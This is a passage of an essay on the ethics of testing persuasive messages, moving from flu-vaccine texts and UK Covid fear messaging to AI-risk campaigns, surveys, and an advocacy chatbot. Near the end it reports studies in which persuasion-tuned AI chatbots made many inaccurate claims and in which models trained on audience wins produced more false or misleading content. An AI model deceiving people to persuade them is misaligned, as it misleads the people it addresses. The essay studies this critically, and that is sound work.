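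Even so, the word "reserved" got much of the credit. Patel told Knowledge at Wharton that the best message had said "reserved for you" instead of saying that the vaccine was available. The University of Pennsylvania's *Insights from the 2025 Nudges in Health Care Symposium* still lists such language among the things that raised vaccination rates. The word may help a little, but the direct comparison does not show that it does. A campaign that tests 18 warnings about AI and then bases a theory on the winner could make the same mistake.

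Whether "reserved for you" gives patients a reason depends on what they take it to mean. Buttenheim and colleagues wanted the phrase to make vaccination seem expected, to make patients feel that the dose was already theirs, and to make them want to return a favour. The suggestion that vaccination is expected could be a reason, since a patient may sensibly infer that the clinic recommends the vaccine. The feeling of ownership is not a reason, because a vaccine protects people equally well whoever it belongs to. A favour could be a reason, but only if the clinic had put a dose aside. If it had plenty of vaccine and set nothing aside for anyone, the text was misleading.

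"Flu shots will be available" does give patients a modest reason to get vaccinated, since they can do it without making another trip. An agency that cared about giving reasons could send that text and lose at most a percentage point or two in its vaccination rate.

Most of the five questions have reassuring answers here. Doctors recommend flu vaccination for all adults, the patients themselves benefit, and a text is mild pressure that they can ignore. These facts explain why few people would be angry to learn about the experiment, even though the researchers had permission to run it without patients' consent. People would excuse a slightly manipulative text about flu much more readily than the same trick in a campaign for a disputed law.

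The average also hid a difference between groups. Among White patients, 36.2% of those who got the "reserved" text were vaccinated, compared with 31.2% of those who got no study text. Among Black patients, the figures were 30.4% and 32.4%. Buttenheim and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs to be replicated. But Oxman and colleagues also ask whether a message is fair to different populations, which an agency can't tell if it looks only at which message did best overall.

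### Raising the sense of threat

The conditions are harder to meet when the message is meant to frighten people. The day before Britain's first lockdown, the behavioural scientists who advised the government's emergency science committee finished a paper on how to get more people to keep their distance. *Options for increasing adherence to social distancing measures, 22 March 2020* (2020) lists ten options, including clearer guidance, new laws and practical help for people stuck at home.

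In the second option, which became notorious, the advisers wrote that many people still did not feel personally threatened, perhaps because few people in their age group were dying. They said the sense of threat "needs to be increased among those who are complacent, using hard-hitting emotional messaging". They added in the next sentence that, to be effective, such messages must also make clear what people can do to reduce the threat.

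Critics later accused the advisers of encouraging the government to terrify its citizens, and some psychologists complained to their professional body. Several advisers replied in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, that the government's attempts to frighten people had gone against its scientific advice. The advisers' paper partly supports both sides. In it, they explicitly recommended raising the sense of threat, but as one of ten options, and they also wanted people to know how to protect themselves.

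The advisers rated each option on six criteria, including its side effects. They thought the side effects of raising the sense of threat "could be negative", but that those of messages about responsibility to others, and of messages about the good that people's actions would do, were positive.

The advice is weakest on the people the advisers called complacent. A healthy 25-year-old who thought the virus was unlikely to kill her was right. Making her feel more threatened could have given her a less accurate idea of her own risk, which is manipulation on Noggle's account if the speaker knows it. A better reason for her to stay at home was that she could infect someone more vulnerable and add to the pressure on hospitals. The advisers gave that reason too, under another option. None of their six criteria covers whether a message would leave people with an accurate picture of their own risk.

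Appeals to responsibility can also be objectionable. *Shame-Sensitive Public Health* criticises a later campaign, "Can you look them in the eyes?", for deliberately using watching eyes to make people feel ashamed. It also argues that people who debate the use of shame in public health mostly ask whether it works and neglect whether it is just.

The advice on threat also did poorly on openness at first. The copy of *Evaluation of options for increasing social distancing* (2023) that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry released is marked as not to be shared beyond the government and its scientific advisers. The government later published the paper, which made the dispute possible, but people deciding how worried to be in March 2020 could not have read it.

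### What frankness costs

Agencies that hold back bad news usually fear that people will act on it. An experiment on COVID-19 vaccines suggests that this fear is partly justified. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (2021), Petersen, Bor and colleagues compared vague, reassuring descriptions of a vaccine with frank ones that disclosed either its good or its bad features. According to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, more than 13,000 people took part, half Danes and half Americans.

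Frank statements of a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to accept it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it reduced trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. An agency that measured only acceptance would therefore reject the frank negative message without learning that it increased trust.

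The experiment measured what people said shortly after reading, so it cannot show whether the extra trust would last until the next health crisis. Other evidence suggests that balanced messages need not reduce trust. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes a British trial from April 2021 in which researchers rewrote persuasive vaccine messages to give the benefits, the risks and the quality of the evidence. Readers found the balanced versions no less trustworthy than the persuasive ones, and people with neutral or negative opinions of the vaccine found them slightly more trustworthy.

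People may become more sceptical of vaccines when agencies are not frank. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who hesitated to get the COVID-19 vaccine. Almost 35% said that the way scientists and politicians talked about COVID-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of those sceptics felt that key information had been missing. But people are not always right about why they changed their minds, and these respondents had doubts to begin with.

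A group that warns about AI could use the same design. It could test a warning with and without the strongest objection to it, and ask readers how much they trust the group as well as whether they support a law. If including the objection lowers support by three points and raises trust by five, the group at least knows how much trust it would give up by leaving the objection out. Including it may benefit such a group less than it would a health agency, because readers who have never heard of the group have little trust in it to lose.

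### Persuasion that looks like information

Rebecca Brown, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks ethicists have accepted persuasion too easily because they define it as giving people reasons. In *'Sneaky' Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication* (2024), she points out that persuaders usually give reasons on only one side. She borrows McKenna's example of Craig, whose doctor talks at length about the advantages of assistive technologies and says little about their disadvantages. Everything Craig hears may be a genuine reason, yet he comes away with a distorted picture.

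Correct numbers can also mislead. Suppose a leaflet says that a drug reduces the risk of a heart attack by 25% and carries a 0.1% risk of liver injury. If the drug cuts heart attacks from four in 1,000 patients to three in 1,000, it prevents one heart attack for each liver injury it causes. Both figures are correct, but most readers would think the benefit was far larger than the harm.

Brown objects most strongly when such a leaflet looks like neutral information. People read a sober text with statistics as they would listen to a doctor, and they assume it contains everything they need to decide. She calls one-sided messages of this kind "sneaky" persuasion. An advertisement that openly tries to shame drink-drivers may have other faults, but people don't mistake it for a balanced summary of the evidence.

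An agency might reply that everyone knows health campaigns want to change behaviour, just as everyone knows what a used-car salesman wants. Brown accepts that this awareness makes the practice less bad. But some readers expect balance, and she thinks it is worse to mislead them than to be candid with readers who don't expect it.

She accepts that in an emergency that threatens large harm to third parties, the need to change people's behaviour might outweigh the duty to be balanced. She thinks it is unlikely to do so when a message concerns only the reader's own health. Oxman and colleagues also allow for emergencies, but they want agencies to admit important uncertainties even then.

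### How strong the evidence on AI is

Some AI warnings have much stronger evidence than others. A family's lawsuit over a teenager's suicide and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents are matters of record. Any estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction is a forecast about something that has never happened, and experts' forecasts differ widely.

For the largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median answer was 5% for a question about AI causing extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, and 10% when a different group answered a question about this happening because humans could not control AI. The second event is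 only one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. The answers therefore depend partly on how the question is worded.

Skilled forecasters gave much lower numbers. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events) put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The median AI expert put it at 3%. Both sets of answers are now years old, and AI has advanced quickly since then, so the same people might answer differently today.

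More recently, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that they fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Most (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. That could mean they would worry more if they knew the arguments, or that people who don't find the subject worrying don't study it.

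A campaign could write several true sentences from these surveys. "Up to half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction" would probably do well in a test. "The typical AI researcher put the chance at 5%" is true for most versions of the question, and "Expert forecasters put it below 1%" is also true. A reader who sees only one of these will misunderstand what experts think. An honest message could read, "Many AI researchers think there is a real chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Others think the chance is tiny, and nobody knows how to measure it." That takes about ten seconds to read aloud, so it would fit in even a short advertisement.

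A group need not give every estimate equal weight. If its staff believe that the chance is 30%, they can say so and explain why, as long as they make clear that this is their own view and that many experts disagree. They should also avoid overstating uncertainty, since Luntz showed how useful doubt can be to people who want nothing done. The University of Copenhagen (2026) describes an experiment with nearly 3,000 Americans that tested the effect of a health authority stressing uncertainty where the research is fairly clear. The researchers based it on a 2025 change in how the CDC described vaccines and autism, and found that even subtle wording changes can significantly affect how people see both vaccines and the authorities.

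The spread also matters less for some policies than for others. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 30% could both want AI companies to report dangerous incidents, because reporting is a small burden and would help them find out who is right. They are more likely to disagree about a long halt to AI development. By the standard Oxman and colleagues propose, a group has a stronger case for persuading people to support the reporting rule than to support the halt, even if it is equally sure that both are needed.

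### The comparison with early 2020

People who warn about AI can reply that this holds them to a stricter standard than anyone applied to health agencies. In March 2020, nobody knew how many people COVID-19 would kill or how well distancing would work. The British advisers admitted that much of their evidence was very recent and not peer reviewed, and that their paper had received little scrutiny. They still recommended persuasion and even compulsion, and few people now think the government should have stayed silent until the evidence was settled.

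The reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks uncertainty rules out persuasion. Oxman and colleagues agree that an urgent and credible threat of serious harm can justify it, and a danger to everyone alive is about as serious as harm can be. But the precautions must be proportionate, and someone has to check whether they work.

Warnings were easier to check in the pandemic. By March 2020, people were already dying of COVID-19 in large numbers, and anyone could see within weeks whether hospitals were filling up. A government that had frightened people too much could find out and change its message, but a group that warns of extinction may not learn for decades whether it exaggerated. Incidents such as the Hugging Face attack provide some feedback, but experts can disagree about what to infer from each one about the larger danger. The group should therefore say in advance what evidence would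 make it more or less worried.

Oxman and colleagues argue that later changes in the rules might have seemed less arbitrary if health agencies had been franker about uncertainty in 2020. The early pandemic shows that it can be right to warn people before the evidence is settled, but it is a poor precedent for hiding the uncertainty from them.

### Mandate, benefit and proportion

A health agency acts for an elected government, but AI risk groups do not. Like other advocacy groups, they can speak without a mandate, but they need one to claim that they speak for the public. Public support is weak evidence of a mandate if a group produced that support with a tested message. A group could come closer to what Oxman and colleagues mean by participation if it asked people what they value before writing any messages. For example, it could ask how much economic growth people would give up to reduce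 a small risk of disaster.

The benefit condition doesn't fit AI warnings well. A flu shot protects the patient who gets it, but someone who signs a petition about AI hardly changes her own chances of survival, because one more signature almost never affects the outcome. If the campaign succeeds, she benefits along with everyone else, but she may also lose something, such as a cheaper service or a job at an AI company.

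Campaigners might instead compare their warnings to messages about masks, which concern harm to others, and the harm from AI could be large enough for the exception that Brown allows. But a person who refuses to wear a mask may infect the person next to him, while ignoring a petition endangers nobody directly, because AI companies and governments control the danger. A message that makes ordinary readers feel guilty about AI is therefore harder to justify than one that asks drivers not to drink, and campaigners should put the most pressure on the people who make decisions in those companies and governments.

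Proportion concerns how frightened people become, and for how long. Someone who reads that AI may kill her children could lose sleep over it for months, which harms her even if the warning is true. The British advisers' rule that a threatening message must also say what people can do is harder to follow for AI than it was for COVID-19. People could lower their risk of COVID-19 the same day by staying at home, but writing to a politician about AI may have no visible effect for years. A group that exaggerates what the letter will achieve is also misleading people.

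A fair message would state how large the group believes the danger is, name a policy that could reduce it, and describe the reader's part as small. The Engagious script named such policies, ending with six specific ones. Some people would find a fair message less stirring, and it might well lose a persuasion test to one that promised more.

### Openness about aims

The last condition would be the easiest for AI risk groups to meet. An explainer video or FAQ page needs the most care, because it looks like information and can mislead in the way Brown describes. If its makers chose each example for how much it raised support for a law, they should say on the page that they support the law and that they tested the material.

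A group can also apply openness to its reasons for choosing a message by writing them in one sentence and asking whether it would print that sentence under the advertisement. It could print "We chose this story because viewers understood it best" without embarrassment, but printing "We chose this story because it makes viewers think such deaths are common" would ruin the advertisement. A note saying only "We tested this message" would be true in both cases and would not help viewers tell them apart.

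## Whether winning messages win by giving reasons

A campaign can honestly print "We chose this story because viewers understood it best" only if it knows why the story scored highest. Usually it knows only the scores. Viewers may have understood the story's point, or the story may have frightened them. If tested messages win because they give better reasons, the audience has little to complain about, whatever Klenk would say about the campaign's motives.

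### What would count as evidence

The most direct test is to remove the argument and keep everything else. Suppose 40% of people who read nothing support a law on AI, and 50% of those who read a campaign's article do. The campaign then tests a second version that keeps the photograph, headline and famous scientist but replaces the argument with a paragraph on the history of computers. If 41% of its readers support the law, the argument accounts for nearly all of the effect. If 49% do, most of the effect came from something else, perhaps the photograph.

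The campaign could also follow the message with a strong objection for some readers and a weak one for others. Readers who are weighing reasons should change their minds more after the strong one. Using only a strong objection wouldn't be enough, because a message that still persuades readers afterward might contain a strong argument or might have frightened them too much for any objection to calm them. Someone outside the campaign should decide beforehand which objection is stronger.

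A lasting effect does not reliably show that a message persuaded people with good reasons. Fright wears off, but people also forget arguments, and they can keep a conclusion for years after forgetting why they accepted it. A campaign learns more from a follow-up survey if it asks people why they hold their view. Comprehension tests also help. If only the readers who can explain an argument change their minds, the argument probably helped persuade them, although people who already lean towards a conclusion may also read the case for it more carefully.

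### How people respond to political information

Much of the general evidence on persuasion comes from politics. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Alexander Coppock (2022) argues that people on both sides of politics change their minds roughly in parallel in response to information. The book draws on 23 randomized experiments, according to *Alexander Coppock*, a profile by the research network EGAP.

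In a draft of the book, Coppock (2019) describes an experiment he ran with two colleagues. Some participants read a newspaper article in which the Republican senator Rand Paul called for a flat tax of 14.5%, and others read nothing. Democrats liked the idea much less than Republicans did, but the article moved both groups towards it by half a point to a point on a seven-point scale. It had a similar effect on about 1,000 people recruited online and on a separate sample of policy professionals. Effects in such experiments are usually small, around five percentage points, and only a third to a half remains after ten days.

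These results count against the idea that people accept or reject political arguments purely out of loyalty, but they don't show that people respond to good reasons. Paul's article persuaded even the professionals, although Coppock says it lacked strong evidence for its claims. Coppock also warns that false information persuades people just as other information does.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, helps explain why the size of a change says little about the quality of the reasoning. If A is a claim and B is a piece of evidence, then

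P(A|B) = P(B|A)P(A) ÷ [P(B|A)P(A) + P(B|not A)P(not A)].

Here P(A) is how likely someone thought the claim was beforehand, and P(A|B) is how likely they should think it is afterwards. In an example of Coppock's, climate sceptics who put the chance that climate change is real at 1% see a report that the earth is warming. They think the probability that scientists would publish such a report is 99% if climate change is real and 98% if it isn't, so their estimate rises only to 1.01%. Someone who also began at 1%, but put those two probabilities at 90% and 10%, would end up at 8.3%. Both have followed the rule perfectly. Whether they reasoned well depends on how far they ought to trust scientists, and we can't tell that from a survey that records only their estimates.

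Researchers often try to learn how a message persuades by measuring a reaction that might come between reading it and changing one's mind, such as fear. Coppock distrusts this method, and writes of his own experiments, "I know whether, but I don't know how." An experimenter can randomly assign who reads an article, but not who is frightened by it. Anxious people, for example, might be quicker to feel fear and also more inclined to support a ban, whatever they read. Fear and support would then be correlated even if fear never changed anyone's mind. Statistical adjustment solves this problem only if the researchers have measured every such trait, and they cannot know that they have.

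### Fear, hope and vivid stories

The same difficulty arises in a master's student's experiment on the emotional tone of AI warnings. The student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. The fearful article covered only the dangers, the hopeful one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

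The fearful article raised people's sense of the risk most, followed by the mixed one. On a seven-point scale, 9% of the fearful article's readers called the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. Its readers were a third as likely as the control group to call the risk extremely low. The fearful article also did most to increase support for a six-month pause on some AI development.

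By contrast, all three articles increased support for a federal agency that would oversee AI as the Food and Drug Administration oversees medicines. Average support was highest among people who read the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were small enough to be due to chance. The fearful and hopeful articles both made people slightly more likely to say they would read about AI risk or discuss it.

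The student then looked for what explained these effects. People who felt more fear saw more risk, but readers found the fearful article less credible, which weakened its effect. Support for regulation correlated with fear and, more strongly, with the belief that regulation would work. That belief is a good reason to support regulation, so the hopeful article may have persuaded some people in the way Klenk asks for. Fear is harder to classify, because a sound argument that something may kill you should frighten you.

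Coppock's objection applies to all of this, because the student measured people's fears and beliefs but could not assign them at random. The student also used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. The student urged caution, having tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a larger experiment, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one short story about a harm such as deepfakes or biased facial recognition. Some stories followed one victim, and others gave figures for the scale of the problem. Both kinds raised concern, but the stories about one victim raised it 0.06 points more on the researchers' measure. Readers also found those stories more vivid, and the difference in vividness statistically accounted for about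 0.04 of the 0.06 points.

A statistic is usually better evidence of how common a harm is than one person's story, so this result suggests that a message can win without giving a better reason. The difference was tiny, though, and a vivid story can help readers understand how a harm comes about. The most compelling story, about a nerve agent designed with AI, was the only one not taken from a news report.

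### An argument about music

Grace and Young (2024) came closer to removing the argument altogether in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. They polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main round. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity with much less power, read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then estimated the chance again. The pollsters introduced one of the eleven, a decoy, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a great deal to music production.

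People rated the decoy the third most compelling of the eleven arguments. The gaps were small, since every argument averaged between 2 and 3, but a relevant argument should easily beat an irrelevant one. This is a problem for any test that asks people what they find compelling, as the Seismic survey did. Seismic's respondents saw four messages side by side, which may have made an empty one easier to spot.

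The decoy did worse at changing estimates, coming third from the bottom. The arguments that Grace and Young considered weakest also did roughly worst. This suggests that the arguments' content had some influence, but the evidence is weak. The ten real arguments raised people's estimates by an average of only 1.3 percentage points. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. If equal numbers read each argument, each had about 45 readers, of whom about nine raised their estimate and seven lowered it. A ranking based on such small numbers could easily come out differently if the test were repeated.

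The argument from expert opinion did worst. The argument was that experts put substantial credence, such as 5%, on human extinction. But the participants' own estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, and one reader of the results suggested that some people had moved towards the experts' lower figure. Those people would have been responding sensibly to a reason, but their answers would have counted against the argument in the poll.

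The order was also different in the pilot described in Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach*, which used a different measure. People rated how much a text had changed their concern, from −1 (less concerned) to 3 (much more concerned). A story about gradually losing control of AI averaged 1.88, a text on experts' views 1.52, and two texts explaining how AI could become dangerous 1.36 and 1.24. With only about 25 readers for each text, chance could account for all of these differences.

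In *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024), Grace and Young argue that AI may give some people the power to create a future that most others would find catastrophic. When they listed counterarguments under each of the ten arguments, one they gave for this argument was that the same is true of anything that gives people more power. Of the people who saw the counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimate of the risk, seven raised it and 12 left it unchanged.

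Many people ended up with estimates lower than their first ones, so the counterarguments did more than cancel out the arguments. A counterargument may also have answered a worry they had before the poll, which would be good reasoning. Or merely seeing a list of objections may have made the whole idea seem doubtful. One reader proposed following each counterargument with a reply. If estimates then rose even when the reply was weak, people would seem to be going along with whatever they had read last. This comparison includes only 40 people, and Grace and Young call the whole exercise a "small and scrappy poll".

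### Before and after a lecture at Harvard

An audience at Harvard also heard objections, but its opinion moved the other way. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke there for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had gathered beforehand. One was that language models might be easier to align with human goals because they learn from human data. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

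Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report 89 people's estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Each person chose one of seven ranges before the event and again afterwards. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but these are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges, so the median answer moved up by only one range. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer both times.

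The change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

We would expect this pattern if the event gave people reasons, because those who already knew the arguments had less to learn. But a confident speaker may also impress newcomers more easily. The experts' result depends on two people who lowered their estimates. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate points such as the one about language models.

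The audience also became more confident in its estimates, newcomers most of all. Kestin and Soares take the link between changed estimates and greater confidence as further evidence that people really updated their beliefs. It probably is, but people can sincerely change their beliefs because of a speaker's manner. A few questions about the content would have been more useful here, such as asking people to explain the objection about language models and Soares's answer to it.

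The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. Even before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Only about half of the roughly 180 attendees completed both surveys. Those who did may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even though their answers were anonymous. No comparison group heard a different talk, and nobody asked the audience again a month later.

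The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such risks, showed news articles or videos about AI to 500 American and Dutch adults. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had more effect than articles, and one CNN clip was especially effective. Two readers tried to explain the clip's success, but neither mentioned its argument. One pointed to the reputation of Stephen Hawking, who appeared in it, and the other to the smooth delivery of another speaker, James Barrat.

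### A chatbot that records which arguments work

The AI Safety and Governance Fund, a nonprofit run by Mikhail Samin, has built a chatbot that argues with visitors about whether AI will kill everyone. Visitors enter a question or objection, along with their age and profession. In *We automatically change people's minds on the AI threat*, Samin (2025) describes the chatbot as a way to automate conversations he had long had in person, with everyone from Uber drivers to parliamentary staff. He would work out what each person was missing and explain it in a way they would find intuitive.

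The AI Safety and Governance Fund's project is a good test of the rival accounts of manipulation, because the group claims to use only valid arguments and also studies which ones have the most effect. Its website, *Preventing AI from killing everyone*, describes part of the work as "automating persuasion on the threat" and says the group collects data on which arguments work better for various demographics. In a funding appeal on Manifund, the group said it would look for messages that convey the technical problem or cause concern "for valid reasons".

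On Noggle's account, the group doesn't manipulate anyone if it believes its arguments and tries to leave people with true beliefs and appropriate fears. On Klenk's account, whether it manipulates people depends on whether it would drop an argument that convinced them without showing them a reason. The group's stated plan implies that it would, but it could only do so if it knew which arguments worked that way.

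Readers questioned the project's approach in the discussion of *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, whose title is slang for convincing people that AI is an existential risk. One of the makers said they were slightly more interested in what convinces people than in what people are curious about once they are reading the chatbot's response. But the maker rejected a reader's suggestion for a friendlier opening, along the lines of "I care about your opinion, please share", partly because it would be misleading. One visitor to the chatbot agreed that building such AI was reckless and compared it to Russian roulette with five of the six chambers loaded, but the chatbot kept trying to convince them that all six were loaded.

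Asking for someone's profession can serve either purpose. A nurse and a programmer may need different explanations of why nobody fully understands what an AI model has learned, and a good teacher would provide them. But if the records showed that retired people defer to famous scientists and that programmers don't, the chatbot might give retired people the scientists' names and give programmers the argument. Every statement could be true, but the group would be choosing what to tell retired people based on what they don't question. Coppock's findings suggest that differences between demographic groups may be smaller than the makers expect, but his experiments gave everyone the same information, whereas the chatbot answers each visitor's own objection.

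The evidence that the chatbot changes minds is thin. After a reply, it asks users to rate the reply's helpfulness from 0 ("Not at all") to 10 ("Completely changed my mind"). Samin reports 24 ratings averaging 4.46, which the group's website describes as users moving "nearly halfway" to a completely changed mind. But someone who found the reply fairly helpful and still disagreed might also choose 5. At least one person who gave a zero was already convinced, and some AI safety researchers, who presumably had nothing to change their minds about, gave positive ratings.

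The ratings also come only from people who chose to use the chatbot and answer. There was no control group, and nobody asked users beforehand what they believed. The group's Reddit advertisements have the same weakness on a larger scale. They attract far more clicks and upvotes than most others there, but the group admitted on Manifund that it did not know how much people's views changed in the long term, or whether they became concerned about the right problem.

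The website's claim that "when both sides have a chance to present their arguments, our side wins" would be worth testing. The Harvard audience moved toward the group's side after hearing both, but the 40 people in Grace and Young's comparison moved the other way. The group could randomly assign visitors to its chatbot or to one that argues, in the same tone and at the same length, that AI poses little danger. It could ask visitors for their estimates before and after, and have them explain the best argument they heard. If both chatbots convinced people equally well, their success would be a poor guide to which side had the better reasons.

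Until someone runs tests like that, neither a campaign nor its critics can tell from a high score how a message persuaded people. For instance, when the Engagious script replaced executives' warnings with a real hacking incident, listeners may have recognised better evidence or just heard a better story. A campaign that wants to defend a winning message as a good explanation could test it against a version without the argument, which would add only one group of respondents to a randomized test.

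## Whether selecting for persuasion costs accuracy

Honest campaigners may pick a misleading message without noticing, because a high score for persuasion does not show how the message persuaded people. This becomes more likely as they test more messages.

### How honest testing can drift

A simple model shows how this happens. Say that the pull of a message, meaning how far it moves readers towards the campaign's conclusion, has two parts:

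pull = A + D

A is the force of the good reasons in the message, and D is the force of any misleading impression it leaves. D is positive when the message makes the danger look greater than the facts warrant, and negative when it makes the danger look smaller. Both average zero across the messages the group writes (for A, zero means reasons of average strength). They are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of messages fall between −1 and +1 on each. The writers are honest and understate the danger as often as they overstate it.

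The group now tests its messages and keeps the one with the greatest pull. If a is the spread of A and d is the spread of D, the winner's expected D is

m × d² ÷ √(a² + d²),

where m is the expected value of the highest of n draws from a standard bell curve. For 18 draws, m is about 1.82, so the best of 18 messages carries an expected D of 1.82 ÷ √2, or about 1.3. The winner will overstate the danger about 95% of the time, although the writers did so only half the time.

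An accuracy filter removes the most misleading messages, which reduces the spread of D. The table compares results without a filter to results with one that cuts the spread to 0.2, assuming the group replaces every message the filter removes.

| Messages tested | A of winner, no filter | D of winner, no filter | A of winner, filter | D of winner, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
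| 18 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 0.13 |

With 18 messages, the filter lowers the winner's total pull from about 2.6 to about 1.9, but the winner gives better reasons. Without the filter, a message with weak reasons can win by leaving a strong false impression. The filter matters more as the group tries more messages. Going from 18 to 1,000 messages adds a full point of D without the filter, but only about 0.06 with it.

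A message can also win by chance, as may have happened in the trial of flu-vaccine texts, but researchers can make this less likely by testing more people. Testing more people does not help when a message wins by giving a misleading impression, because the impression affects the real audience just as it affected the panel, and it can even make the problem worse. If random error in the survey also has a spread of 1, the winner of 18 messages has a D of about 1.05, and this rises towards 1.3 as the sample grows and the error shrinks.

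The model leaves out several things that could make the problem smaller. A writer with only one sentence may have to choose between giving a reason and scaring the reader, so A and D may be negatively correlated. With a correlation of −0.5, the best of 18 messages has a D of about 0.9. Eighteen messages on six themes, like those in the Seismic study, also overlap too much to count as 18 independent attempts. And if readers notice exaggeration and dislike it, testing will filter it out.

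The model leaves out other things that could make the problem larger. It covers only one round of testing, but a team that rewrites its winning message and tests again may add a little D each time. The model also assumes that the writers' errors average out. If the writers all share a mistaken belief about AI, their typical message is already misleading, and comparing their messages with each other will not reveal the mistake.

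### Chatbots that argue with facts

How much D matters in practice depends on how much it varies among real messages, and nobody has measured this for AI warnings. The largest studies to measure both persuasion and accuracy tested AI systems that argue about politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with an AI model that tried to change their minds, and then rated their agreement again.

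The researchers randomly assigned the AI's strategy, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or giving facts and evidence. An AI system then picked out 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and another with access to web search rated their accuracy. Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, and their ratings correlated with the AI's at 0.84.

Giving facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers simply told the AI to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to moral values did worse than this plain instruction. Each extra claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This is encouraging for people who defend message testing, since facts can at least give people a reason to change their minds.

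However, many of the claimed facts were wrong. When researchers told a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conversations, the AI made about 22 claims, and almost 30% of them were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, while the average conversation had about one.

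One part of the study closely resembles choosing among 18 lines. The researchers trained an AI model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the one with the highest predicted effect was used. Among the open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The loss of accuracy was real but small, even with selection at every turn. The true loss may be larger, because the fact-checking covered one claim at a time. A true claim that left a false impression was rated accurate, though it would count towards D.

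Other results suggest that persuasion and accuracy need not conflict. Among models that Hackenburg and colleagues trained in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training models to imitate persuasive past conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points and left persuasion about the same. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. After allowing for the total number of claims, they found no evidence that false claims helped. Apparently, the AI made more mistakes because it said more, and the amount of information persuaded people.

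A small group with 18 hand-written lines can largely avoid this problem, because each line makes one or two claims and a careful person could check them all in a day or two. The finding applies more directly to a group that runs a chatbot, as the AI Safety and Governance Fund does. Nobody can check each reply before a visitor reads it, and a chatbot tuned for persuasion may learn to make more claims than it can get right.

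### Training an AI to win

Picking the best of 12 replies doesn't change the AI that wrote them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when the AI is trained on the results. They used two small AI models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and an audience of 20 characters, simulated by another AI, chose between them. They then trained the model on the winning versions. In one variant, they also trained it to predict what the audience would say about each version.

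The table shows results for that variant. The gain is how far above 50% the trained model scored when the audience compared its messages with the untrained model's. An AI judge decided which messages contained false or misleading claims.

| Task | Model | Gain | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Campaign statements | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
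| Social media posts | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
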